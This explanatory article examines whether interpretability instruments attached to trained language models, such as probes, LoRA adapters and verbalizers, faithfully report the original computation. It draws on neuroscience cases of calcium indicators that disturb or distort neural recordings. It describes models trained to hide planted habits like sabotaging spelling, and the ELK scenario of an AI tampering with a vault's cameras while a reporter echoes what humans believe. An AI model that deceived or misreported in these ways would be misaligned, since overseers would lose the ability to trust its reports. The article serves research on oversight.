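# Whether instruments added to a model after training faithfully report its original computation

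## Instruments, reports and the three ways a report can be wrong

Researchers who want to know what a finished AI model computes usually have to attach something to it. A language model's intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so people train a small classifier to read them, a second model to describe them, or a simplified copy of one layer that is easier to follow. An instrument is any such attachment trained after the model's own training has ended. The original model is the trained model before the instrument is attached, and the instrumented model is the model running with the instrument in place. The instrument's output is its report, which may be a label, a score, a sentence or a circuit diagram. It is difficult to tell whether the report describes what the original model computed.

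Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built an instrument for getting language models to describe their own habits. They made several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, each with a habit they had chosen. One version, asked to fix spelling, put in extra mistakes. They then trained a single small set of added weights across those versions, so that each one would describe its own habit when asked about itself. The added weights also work on models outside the training set. With the weights attached, a model that other researchers have trained to hide a habit will often describe it correctly in response to a general question.

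But plain Llama, which nobody had taught any of the habits, also reports having habits when the instruments are attached to it. Shenoy and colleagues found that many of the habits it reported came from the training set.

When a model with these weights attached writes that it sabotages spelling, the original model may have that habit, the added weights may have created it, or there may be no habit and the added weights may only have learned to produce sentences of that kind. The text is the same in all three cases.

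### Layers, activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the list after layer n as

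hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁) + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

where h′ₙ is the list once attention has made its contribution. Each layer adds to a running total, known as the residual stream. Whatever enters the total early is there for all the later layers to use, and that includes anything an instrument adds.

The numbers in these lists are activations, and they change with every input. The layers multiply the activations by matrices, whose entries are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Freezing a weight means keeping it fixed during training.

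A probe is the simplest instrument. It takes the activations h at one layer and predicts some property of the input, for instance whether a sentence is true:

ŷ = g(W_probe · h + b)

Researchers fit the probe's parameters, W_probe and b, on labelled examples while the model's own weights stay frozen. The function g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to instruments added after training in general, because nothing in the model's training made their explanations a valid account of its computation.

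### The adapter formula

The added weights in the Llama case were an adapter of the kind known as LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it as a cheap way to fine-tune very large models. Take one weight matrix W and freeze it. Then train two thin matrices, A and B, and run the model with

W′ = W + sBA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 8, A reduces an incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The multiplier s sets the strength of the adapter's contribution and is usually α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the user picks.

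When s is zero, W′ equals W exactly, whatever values training has given A and B. Hu and colleagues also start B at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before the first training step. This exactness depends on keeping the adapter separate, because merging BA into W, as engineers often do to save time, can introduce rounding errors. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) merged their adapters for one stage of training and kept them separate for another. They had to correct for a numerical mismatch between the two, though it turned out to be negligible. It is safer to keep an untouched copy of W than to recover it by subtracting BA from the merged weights.

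A larger problem with using an adapter as an instrument is that the guarantee applies only when the adapter is off, but the model produces every report with it on.

The matrix W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. The adapter adds 4,096 × 8 for B and 8 × 4,096 for A, or 65,536 in total, one for every 256 in W. The share is usually smaller over a whole model, because most adapters change only some of the matrices. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices of a nine-billion-parameter model had 8.9 million numbers, or 0.097% of the total.

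The adapter can change W substantially despite the 0.097% figure. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can take, but the strength of the change depends on the values in A and B and on s, which can be large. The adapters in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* had a multiplier of 2, while *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of how training on risky financial advice can make a model misbehave more widely, used a rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so all 16.8 million entries of W can shift, though not independently of one another.

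The mechanism is easiest to see at rank 1, where A is a single row a and B is a single column b. For an input list x, the adapter computes one number, a·x, and adds s(a·x)b to the matrix's output. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses a rank-1 adapter, less than 0.03% the size of its 32-billion-parameter model, so that a researcher can record and study one number per token for each adapted matrix. If b lies along a direction that later layers already respond to strongly, that number can greatly change what those layers compute.

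Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers in a seven-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same paper uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the model at 88% before this training. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for training all 7.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which can hardly hold a method for solving word problems, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. Small adapters do have limits, and Hu and colleagues expected low-rank ones to fall short on tasks far from the original training, such as work in another language.

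Shenoy and colleagues draw the same inference about self-description. On a 14-billion-parameter model, adding a single list of numbers at one layer raised the rate of correct self-reports to 2.38 times the baseline, and they conclude that the information was already accessible and needed only light elicitation. A LessWrong critique, *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, accepts the result but suggests that a small change may move the model into a persona that confesses, in which case the false confessions would be a quirk of that persona. The large effect of such a small adapter is consistent with both explanations.

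### What an instrument can write to

Since size is a poor guide, it makes more sense to sort instruments by what they can change. There are three more kinds besides probes and adapters. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate another, so that people can interpret it instead of the original. A transcoder imitates a single layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, with only a few of its parts active at a time, and replaces the layer during analysis.

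| What the instrument can write to | Examples | What holds by construction | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it only reads | Probes; verbalizers that work on copied activations | The original model's outputs do not change | Whether the report comes from the activations, and whether the model uses what the instrument found |
| The place of a layer, or of the whole model, during analysis | Transcoders; surrogates | The original weights stay intact, and the original model returns when the stand-in comes out | Whether the stand-in gives the same outputs, and by the same steps |
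| The model's weights or architecture | Adapters; full fine-tuning; added layers | A separate adapter at s = 0 restores the original; after full fine-tuning only a saved copy does | Whether the model that produces the report still computes what the original did |

Whether an instrument only reads a model or also changes it depends on more than the wiring. Suppose a developer adds a second output to a model, a small "head" that answers questions from the activations of a late layer. If the earlier layers are frozen while the head trains, the head only reads the activations. If the training signal flows back into those layers, the developer has trained the head into the model, even though the wiring is the same. A probe can also be used to change the computation. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers add a multiple of the direction a probe has found to the activations, to see whether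 the model's behaviour shifts. This test is useful, but while it runs the probe is no longer only reading the activations.

Madsen and colleagues instead built a module of human-readable concepts, about 4% of the model's parameters, into Steerling-8B. They trained it together with the rest of the model, so there is no separate original model for its explanations to misdescribe. Researchers have to rely on instruments for existing models that lack such a module.

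### Disturbance, substitution and mismatch

**Disturbance** occurs when the instrument changes the model it measures. Neuroscientists have the same problem with calcium indicators, proteins that light up when a nerve cell is active but can also alter the cell. In one example with a language model, an adapter trained only on lists of numbers makes the model name the wolf as its favourite animal.

That example comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told one model to love wolves and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers, then trained an adapter for a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked about animals, the second model used the word "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers without the adapter and 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter. The effect depended on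 the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When the prompt used in training was missing at test time, the figure was 12.9%. Someone who tested the adapted model only with an empty system prompt would have concluded that the adapter had almost no effect on its animal preferences. The adapter is the same kind of object as the one that produces confessions from Llama, although Nief and colleagues did not build it as an instrument.

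In **substitution**, the report comes from the input text, the training labels or the instrument's own knowledge. For example, a verbalizer might work out the prompt from the activations, then describe what any reader of that prompt would guess. Barez and colleagues note that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common in existing verbalizers. Plain Llama's false confessions are also substitution, because they come from the training labels. A good report should contain privileged information, meaning information in the activations that nobody could get from the model's input and output text.

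**Mismatch** occurs when the instrument distorts the signal or reproduces the model's results by different steps. For example, suppose a model adds two numbers digit by digit and carries, while a surrogate for the model looks up the sum in a stored table. Their answers always agree, but a diagram drawn from the surrogate shows a table that the model never had. The surrogate has perfect fidelity, which means its outputs match the model's over a stated set of inputs. It has no mechanistic faithfulness, because it doesn't reach those outputs by the same internal steps.

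These failures can look alike from outside, and telling them apart sometimes takes a second experiment. For example, an experimenter could give the model that reports sabotaging spelling some spelling to correct, once with the adapter off and once with it on. If errors appear both times, the report is right about the original model. If they appear only with the adapter on, the report is true of the instrumented model but false of the original, which is disturbance. If no errors appear either time, substitution is the likely explanation, though a habit that needs a rare trigger would give the same result.

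### Three measures of agreement

KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. For each possible next token, let p be its probability under the original model and q its probability under the instrumented one:

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Suppose the original model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the instrumented model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0, or 0.108 − 0.081 = 0.027. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Equal distributions give zero. The order of the models matters, and swapping them here gives 0.029.

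Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. If they match at 940 of 1,000 positions, top-1 agreement is 94%. A lower KL divergence doesn't always mean higher top-1 agreement. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the models rank different tokens first. In the first example, the divergence was over thirty times as large, but both models ranked "yes" first.

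A low average divergence can hide a large error at a single position. Suppose the instrumented model matches the original perfectly at 999 positions, but at the last one it gives a probability of 0.0067 to a token of which the original was certain. The divergence there is 5 nats, but the average over all 1,000 positions is 0.005 nats. That one position may be where the model decided whether to comply with a dangerous request.

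Fraction of variance explained measures how closely an instrument's reconstruction matches the real activations. Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs, and a transcoder predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances of the true values from their mean of 5 add up to 20, so the fraction explained is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. This score doesn't account for how much each component of the signal affects the model's answer. If one component accounts for 99% of the variance and another, with 1%, determines the answer, an instrument can drop the second and still score 0.99.

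All three measures assess disturbance or mismatch, and none can detect a report that comes from the wrong source. A read-only instrument always scores perfectly on the first two because it does not change the model's outputs.

### A reporter that scores perfectly and is wrong

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard argument against relying on training to prevent substitution. Rewarding correct reports and penalizing wrong ones might not force the instrument to learn to read the model.

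Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system controlling a vault with a diamond inside. Its core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure picks plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, while others put a convincing fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly for the second kind of plan, the predictor has to represent the fake or the tampering somewhere in its internal state. So they add a second output head, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

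People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the training examples come from a weak AI at the controls, whose tampering is always obvious. Two different reporters fit those examples. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms, finding the diamond by searching the positions in space that the predictor tracks. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to compute what a person would believe after seeing them. The two give the same answers wherever the person's belief is correct, so they have identical loss, the error that training reduces. If the labellers make even occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. If a stronger AI later swaps the diamond for a fake that no viewer could spot, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers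 that it is still there.

Better labels solve only part of the problem. A person could operate the vault, devise tricks to fool other people, and label the results knowing what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that imitates a naive viewer, but not one that makes the best inferences possible within human understanding. That reporter would check for every trick a person might invent and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

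Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers respond to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds consistent with the footage. Its answers then depend on the activations but don't translate anything in them. A natural test of an instrument is to alter the activations and see whether the report changes. This test can catch a report that doesn't depend on the activations, but a report that changes may still be a substitution.

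The argument is a theoretical worst-case one, so Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if it could plausibly produce a bad reporter. They also thought it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, and they left open which of the two it would favour in practice. They showed that a good training score is not enough to tell which reporter training has produced, and that the evidence has to come from cases where the two would answer differently. Nobody can label such a case in the vault example. With today's language models, researchers can create one by planting a behaviour through training, so they know the right report in advance. They can also compare the instrument with a sham, a control of the same size and training that lacks the information the instrument is meant to report. If the sham does equally well, the instrument's reports did not depend on that information.

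## How calcium indicators and reporter mice changed or distorted what they measured

Calcium indicators are instruments that neuroscientists put inside each cell whose activity they want to record. Cells make one popular indicator, GCaMP, from a gene the experimenter adds. In some mice, GCaMP seems to disturb the brain by causing seizures. There is also a mismatch between its signal and the cells' activity, because in ordinary recordings it misses most single nerve impulses and blurs the timing of the rest. Neuroscientists have developed controls for both problems, and many have counterparts for AI models.

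### How GCaMP turns calcium into light

When a neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting a millisecond or two, calcium flows into the cell. GCaMP responds to that calcium. *Improved calcium sensor GCaMP-X overcomes the calcium channel perturbations* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes GCaMP's three joined parts: calmodulin, a protein that binds calcium; M13, a short piece of another protein; and a rearranged green fluorescent protein. Once calcium has bound, calmodulin closes on M13. This changes the chemical state of the fluorescent protein's light-emitting part, and the cell gets brighter.

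Researchers usually work with ΔF/F, the change in brightness divided by the baseline brightness. A cell that goes from 100 units to 120 has a ΔF/F of 0.2. This measures spikes indirectly, because calcium rises after a spike and the indicator brightens after the calcium rises, each with its own delay. Among versions of the calcium indicator GCaMP, GCaMP6s gives a stronger signal than GCaMP6f but responds more slowly.

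Experimenters can deliver the indicator gene by injecting a modified virus into the brain, or they can breed mice that carry it from birth, usually by crossing a driver line with a reporter line. Rashbrook, Brash and Ruhrberg (2022) explain this crossing method in *Cre toxicity in mouse models of cardiovascular physiology and disease*. The driver line carries the gene for Cre, an enzyme that cuts DNA. A promoter, which is a stretch of DNA, turns the Cre gene on only in certain cells. In the reporter line, a stop sequence sits in front of the indicator gene, between two short DNA tags called LoxP sites. Cre cuts out the stop sequence, so only cells that make Cre make the indicator.

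The choice of driver therefore decides which cells glow. Emx1-Cre mice make Cre in excitatory neurons, and Rbp4-Cre mice make it mainly in those of layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex. The reporter line Ai93 makes GCaMP6f only in cells that have both Cre and tTA, a protein from a third added gene. The antibiotic doxycycline stops tTA from working, so an experimenter can keep the indicator off for weeks by adding the drug to the drinking water. The mouse then has three foreign genes, any of which might harm it.

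### Epilepsy-like events in GCaMP mice

In *Aberrant Cortical Activity in Multiple GCaMP6-Expressing Transgenic Mouse Lines*, Steinmetz, Buetfering and colleagues (2017) found abnormal activity using electrodes, which work whether or not a cell contains GCaMP. All four mice they recorded that carried Emx1-Cre, tTA and Ai93 together had large, brief electrical events in the cortex, one every two to ten seconds. The events exceeded a millivolt, lasted longer than 10 milliseconds and spread over more than a millimetre, so they could not have come from a single neuron. They looked like interictal spikes, the discharges that occur between seizures in people with epilepsy. Ten mice of five other kinds, including four wild-type mice with no added genes, had none.

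Under the microscope, the same events appeared as flashes across the cortex. Steinmetz and colleagues found them in 63 of 175 mice from 17 genotypes and four laboratories. Among mice with Emx1-Cre, Ai93 and tTA, the events appeared in 30 of the 32 imaged over a full hemisphere, but in only 16 of the 43 imaged through smaller windows. The events were strongest towards the front and side of the brain and often did not reach the visual cortex, a commonly studied area, so a laboratory with a small window there could easily have concluded that its mice were healthy.

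The events were also hard to detect from behaviour. Mice with and without them learned and performed trained tasks about equally well, and their visual responses resembled those of wild-type mice when the researchers excluded periods containing events. Thirteen of 91 mice in the affected groups had seizures, compared with none of 92 others. Nobody watched the cages around the clock, so the true number may be higher.

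A breeding accident gave the best evidence about the cause. Cre is sometimes active in a parent's egg or sperm cells, where it cuts out the stop sequence. The offspring then inherit a reporter gene with no stop sequence in any cell, so GCaMP appears wherever tTA is active. All four Rbp4-Cre mice with this widespread expression had the abnormal events, and none of the 11 without it did. If widespread expression made no difference, the chance that the four affected mice would be exactly those four is 1 in 1,365. In another driver line, Rorb-Cre, 5 of the 8 mice with widespread expression had the events, and none of the 3 without it did.

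Both groups of Rbp4 mice had the same genetic background and the same levels of Cre and tTA. The main difference was that one group made GCaMP in many more cells, and possibly in larger amounts. Therefore, neither damage from tTA nor a seizure-prone strain could explain the result alone, though either might have made the animals more vulnerable.

Steinmetz and colleagues also tested whether timing mattered. They gave doxycycline to mice with Emx1-Cre, tTA and Ai93 from birth to seven weeks of age, which should have prevented GCaMP from appearing while the brain developed. GCaMP rose to normal levels within three to four weeks after treatment stopped. No treated mouse had a detectable event, and the researchers followed most of them past 30 weeks, whereas three of five untreated mice had events by week 13. The treated group was small, and its size appears as 14, 13 and 11 in different places.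 Because doxycycline works by disabling tTA, this experiment could not distinguish harm caused by GCaMP from harm caused by tTA, as the Rbp4 comparison could.

The treatment clearly reduced the events in the imaged area, but two treated mice still had seizures, even though the researchers never detected an event in them. The imaging covered only part of the cortex, above the area that handles touch, so abnormal activity may have occurred elsewhere.

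Steinmetz and colleagues concluded that GCaMP is probably the main cause of the events, perhaps specifically through its effects during development. They could not say which cell types or brain regions are vulnerable, at what age, or whether some versions of the indicator are worse than others. Cre may contribute, since none of the 27 mice without it had events. They also warned that mice without visible events still carry a protein that binds calcium, and that nobody has a complete definition of normal activity to compare them with.

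### Indicators delivered by virus

Injecting a virus into an adult animal avoids exposure during development, but it has caused other disturbances. *Aberrant hippocampal Ca2+ microwaves following synapsin-dependent adeno-associated viral expression of Ca2+ indicators* (Masala, Mittag and colleagues, 2024) describes patches of high calcium, 200 to 300 micrometres wide, that moved through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at 5 to 25 micrometres a second. None of four wild-type mice had these microwaves two weeks after injection, but all four did by four to six weeks. Laboratories at four institutes in three countries saw them, using several versions of GCaMP and a red indicator from a different family.

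The microwaves occurred in the hippocampal areas CA1 and CA3. The researchers did not see them in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, or in the cortex. Microwaves were also more common at the higher dose, occurring in four of five mice given the full concentration of virus and three of seven given half. The half-dose mice had also carried the virus for two weeks less, but in a statistical model covering 28 injections, dose and time each had an effect.

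Masala and colleagues first noticed the microwaves in mice with a genetic form of epilepsy, where all five animals had them. Three of six mice with a model of Alzheimer's disease had them too. Wild-type mice given the same virus had similar waves, so the indicator was the likelier cause. Without the wild-type mice, the researchers could easily have mistaken the waves for a new symptom of epilepsy. In any study of a sick animal, an abnormal recording could come from the illness or the instrument, and researchers can tell which only by using the same instrument in healthy animals.

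To prevent microwaves, the researchers used two viruses together to put GCaMP into a sparse set of excitatory cells. None of the five mice treated this way had microwaves. But the method changed the cell types, the number of labelled cells and probably the amount of indicator all at once, so the result doesn't show which of these had caused the microwaves.

Masala and colleagues saw nothing abnormal in the dentate gyrus of three mice, but *Expression of GCaMP6s in the dentate gyrus induces tonic–clonic seizures* (Teng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports full seizures. Teng and colleagues injected four mice with a virus carrying GCaMP6s and recorded electrical activity from the surface of the brain for 12 weeks. One mouse died. Most seizures came between the sixth and eighth weeks, and they then stopped in the three surviving mice. Teng and colleagues used a different promoter from Masala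 and colleagues, which may explain the different results. When they used Masala and colleagues' promoter and another type of virus, they recorded one seizure in one of four mice.

As a control, Teng and colleagues gave four mice a virus carrying only green fluorescent protein, which glows but does not bind calcium. None had seizures, so the surgery, the virus and the burden of making a foreign protein probably did not cause the seizures in the other mice. When they diluted the GCaMP6s virus fifty-fold, only one of four mice had a seizure, and it had just one. They write that GCaMP6f caused no seizures, though they mention one event in one mouse in a figure legend. Mice given the newer jGCaMP8s averaged 114 seizures each, and two of the four died.

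Teng and colleagues traced the effect to granule cells, the main excitatory cells of the dentate gyrus. Putting GCaMP6s only into these cells still caused seizures, while putting it only into either of two other cell types did not. In brain slices taken seven weeks after injection, granule cells with GCaMP6s fired more spikes in response to the same current than cells with plain fluorescent protein. Most of the difference had gone by week ten.

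GCaMP6f is not safe under all conditions. Steinmetz and colleagues found the most abnormal events in mice that made it, though in far more of the brain and from an earlier age. A test that finds no problems with an indicator applies only to the region, dose, promoter and number of weeks tested.

### The calmodulin inside GCaMP

GCaMP may cause harm by binding calcium that the cell needs for its own signals, an explanation that both Steinmetz and colleagues and Teng and colleagues consider likely. Yang and colleagues object that any calcium-binding protein would do the same, so this cannot account for GCaMP's particular side effects. They point instead to the calmodulin in GCaMP as the cause.

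Some of a neuron's own calmodulin sits on L-type calcium channels and helps control how they open and close. Yang and colleagues found that the calmodulin in GCaMP competes for the same place. In cultured neurons with GCaMP6f, the calcium currents through these channels were larger and shut off more sharply than normal. The channels also trigger signals that turn on genes in the nucleus, so the disturbance can affect a cell's growth as well as its electrical behaviour.

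GCaMP3, an early version of the indicator, stunted the branches of neurons when it filled the nucleus, but made them grow longer than normal when it stayed outside. Averaging over a mixed population could partly cancel these opposite effects and hide the disturbance. GCaMP6f built up in the nucleus, and the ratio of its brightness inside the nucleus to outside rose from 0.29 after half a week to 0.99 after three weeks. By the tenth day, more than 60% of the neurons showed signs of programmed cell death, compared with about 20% of neurons with plain fluorescent protein.

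Yang and colleagues built a modified indicator, GCaMP-X, with an extra segment that binds the indicator's calmodulin when it holds no calcium, which keeps the calmodulin away from the cell's channels. In *Chronic Ca2+ imaging of cortical neurons with long-term expression of GCaMP-X*, Geng, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested it in living mice for up to 13 weeks. GCaMP-X never filled the nucleus, even though they injected its virus at ten times the concentration used for ordinary GCaMP. Ordinary GCaMP filled the nucleus in a growing share of neurons, and those neurons responded less when the researchers moved the animal's whiskers.

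In cultured neurons with ordinary GCaMP, the slow calcium rhythm faded and had often stopped by day 28, but it continued in neurons with GCaMP-X. Each indicator was measuring its own effect, however, so the apparent loss of rhythm could have come from a failing sensor rather than failing cells. The neurons' branches provide separate evidence, since they often broke with ordinary GCaMP but stayed largely healthy with GCaMP-X.

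GCaMP-X still binds calcium, so if binding calcium had caused this damage, a larger dose should have caused at least as much. The result favours the calmodulin explanation for the damage in these experiments, but it does not settle what caused the events in the mice of Steinmetz and colleagues. Geng and colleagues also found the old side effects in jGCaMP7b, a newer indicator with better optical performance.

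### Harm from Cre, and the control that most studies left out

Cre can damage cells even when it has no intended target. The mouse genome contains no natural LoxP sites, but Rashbrook and colleagues cite a search that found 619 sequences similar enough for Cre to recognize, 227 of them inside known genes. Cutting at one of these could leave broken DNA. Mice that make Cre in heart muscle have developed weak hearts and more cell death even when they had no LoxP-tagged gene for Cre to remove.

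The right control is an animal that has Cre but no LoxP-tagged gene. Many studies use a form of Cre that stays inactive until the animal receives the drug tamoxifen, and their controls are littermates without Cre that also receive tamoxifen. These controls account for harm from the drug but not from the activated enzyme. In newborn mice, activating the enzyme stunted the growth of blood vessels in the retina, and 150 micrograms of tamoxifen did more damage than 50.

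Rashbrook and colleagues report that only 10 of 222 studies using one such line mentioned the proper control, though some others may have used it without saying so. Breeding is one reason to leave it out. The usual cross produces the animal of interest in half the offspring but no controls, while a cross that produces both yields, on average, only one of each in every eight offspring. For a GCaMP mouse, the equivalent control would carry Cre and tTA but no indicator gene.

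An added gene usually inserts at a random place in the genome, where it may disrupt other genes. One widely used Cre gene inserted into a histone gene and caused a loss of dopamine neurons. To check for this kind of damage, researchers can map the insertion site or repeat the experiment in a line made independently by another group. Retinal vessels grew poorly in two lines whose Cre genes had inserted at different places, so the insertion site was probably not the cause.

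Leaked expression, which occurred in the Rbp4 mice, calls for a DNA test on each animal. Steinmetz and colleagues tested tail samples to see whether the stop sequence was still there. A simpler check is to look for the glow in littermates that did not inherit Cre, which should be dark. Breeders can usually prevent the leak by not using females that carry both Cre and the LoxP-tagged gene. Even without seizures, a leak makes the label wrong. A glowing cell in an Rbp4 mouse should be a layer 5 neuron, but after a leak it is only a cell in which tTA was active. This resembles substitution, because the label no longer comes from the property it is supposed to mark.

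A direct way to test whether a calcium indicator disturbs neural activity is to record with a different instrument in animals with and without the indicator. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, recorded with electrodes from 17 wild-type mice and 19 with GCaMP6f. Firing rates were similar. In the two lines with dense GCaMP in excitatory cells, slightly more of the spikes came in bursts, but the neurons' responses to images changed little. Neither line was Emx1-Cre, so the result does not rule out disturbance in the mice with the most abnormal events.

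### How many spikes the light misses

Even when GCaMP doesn't alter a neuron's activity, its fluorescence is an incomplete record of that activity. In *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) measured how incomplete it is. They touched a glass electrode to one neuron at a time in anaesthetized mice while imaging the same neuron, so they could compare its fluorescence with its actual spikes. They kept 48 of 213 neurons after quality checks.

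They filmed each cell in close-up at around 150 frames a second, then reduced the resolution and frame rate to match an ordinary experiment, which covers hundreds of neurons at 30 frames a second. They tuned their detector to each neuron using its known spikes. The table gives the share of events the detector found when they allowed false alarms in 1% of the empty periods.

| Mouse line and indicator | One spike, close-up | One spike, ordinary view | Two spikes, close-up | Two spikes, ordinary view |
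|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emx1, GCaMP6s | 70% | 32% | 90% | 55% |
| tetO, GCaMP6s (three neurons) | 80% | 43% | 100% | 89% |
| Emx1, GCaMP6f | 60% | 21% | 80% | 42% |
| Cux2, GCaMP6f | 40% | 16% | 66% | 24% |

Most laboratories have no electrode on the cell, so they can't tune a detector this way and instead use spike inference, software that estimates spikes from the light alone. Huang and colleagues found that, at the same false-alarm rate, three of the best programs often detected fewer than 10% of single spikes, the most common kind of event, but about 80% of bursts of five. Close-up images helped only a little, so sharper images did not remove the need to know how a particular neuron's brightness relates to its spikes.

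Some of the light also comes from the wrong place. The glow of surrounding fibres, the neuropil, leaks into the measurement of each cell, and researchers correct for it by subtraction:

F_cell = F_measured − r · F_neuropil

The best value of r averaged 0.82 for neurons with GCaMP6f. If r is too small, activity in neighbouring cells looks like activity in the recorded cell, and if it is too large, some of the cell's real activity is removed.

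### How the distortion changes conclusions

*A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that missing spikes change what a study finds, as well as making the recordings noisier. Mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited a little over a second, and licked left or right to show where it had been. The researchers recorded from the same part of the motor cortex, at matching depths, with electrodes in some mice and GCaMP in others.

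Some neurons changed their preference during a trial, for example by firing more before left licks at first and more before right licks later. Electrode recordings showed this in 31% of neurons, compared with 4% to 5% in imaging with GCaMP6s. For GCaMP6f, the figures were 20% with electrodes at matching depths and 3% with imaging. Recordings from inside single cells showed it in 26% of neurons. These recordings don't need the software that sorts electrode signals, which can merge two neurons into one, so merging probably doesn't explain the gap. More than a tenth of the neurons would have had to be complete mergers to account for it.

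The slow fading of the glow accounts for much of the difference between the imaging and electrode results. If the light decays with a time constant of one second, 61% of a neuron's glow remains half a second after it falls silent. This makes a drop in firing easy to miss, though a rise still stands out. In these mice, neurons that preferred left licks were more likely than right-preferring neurons to signal by firing less. The researchers therefore found a surplus of right-preferring neurons with GCaMP6s, but no significant difference with electrodes.

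The indicator also changed the timing of activity across the whole population. In electrode recordings, the activity of many neurons peaked together at the transitions between stages of the task, but with GCaMP the peaks came later and spread out, so the neurons seemed to fire in a sequence. That sequence came mostly from the indicator, and a researcher could have built a theory of the motor cortex around it.

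Slow indicators sometimes gave better predictions than electrodes. A classifier trained on GCaMP6s signals predicted which side the mouse would lick more accurately than one trained on spikes at each moment, although the GCaMP6s classifier's accuracy rose later. Fluorescence at any moment is an average over recent activity, which reduces noise. When Wei and colleagues averaged the spikes over one second, the advantage disappeared. The accuracy of a classifier or probe is therefore poor evidence that the signal it uses is faithful.

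### How far a model of the indicator closed the gap

Wei and colleagues tried to correct the imaging data with spike inference. At best, this raised the share of neurons that changed preference from 5% to 18%, compared with 31% in the electrode recordings. One of the two main programs lowered the share below 5%. The relation between spikes and light varied widely from neuron to neuron, which makes it hard to infer spikes from light.

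They had more success converting spikes to fluorescence. Their model takes real spikes and calculates the glow they would have produced. It replaces each spike with a pulse that rises quickly and decays slowly, adds the pulses together, and passes the total through a curve that levels off at high values. They fitted it to neurons whose spikes and glow they had recorded together. When they applied it to the electrode data, the synthetic recordings reproduced most of the differences between the electrode and imaging data. Neurons that changed preference became scarce and the peaks spread out. A measure of how tightly the peaks clustered fell from 1.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.49 in the real imaging data for the same indicator. However, the model exaggerated how much of the population's activity a few shared patterns could explain.

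Siegle and colleagues tried the same approach on a much larger scale in the visual cortex, with 41,578 imaged neurons and 11,030 recorded with electrodes. Both sets of mice saw the same images on nearly identical equipment. The two methods gave similar results for which images neurons preferred. But a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and responsive neurons looked more selective in the imaging data.

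Bursts explain much of the difference in selectivity between electrode recordings and calcium imaging. An electrode recording counts each spike equally, whether or not it is part of a burst. With GCaMP, a burst of four spikes can produce a signal ten times as large as isolated spikes do, which exaggerates a neuron's response to its preferred image. Measured selectivity also depends on the program used to detect calcium events. For one neuron, a standard selectivity score was 0.91 with one program and 0.45 with another.

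Siegle and colleagues compared the electrode and imaging data using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For selectivity in response to moving gratings, the distance averaged 0.41. It fell to 0.14 after they passed the electrode data through a spike-to-fluorescence model, while random subsets of the imaging data differed from one another by 0.064. The model therefore removed most of the gap in selectivity, but it did not reduce the gap in how many neurons responded.

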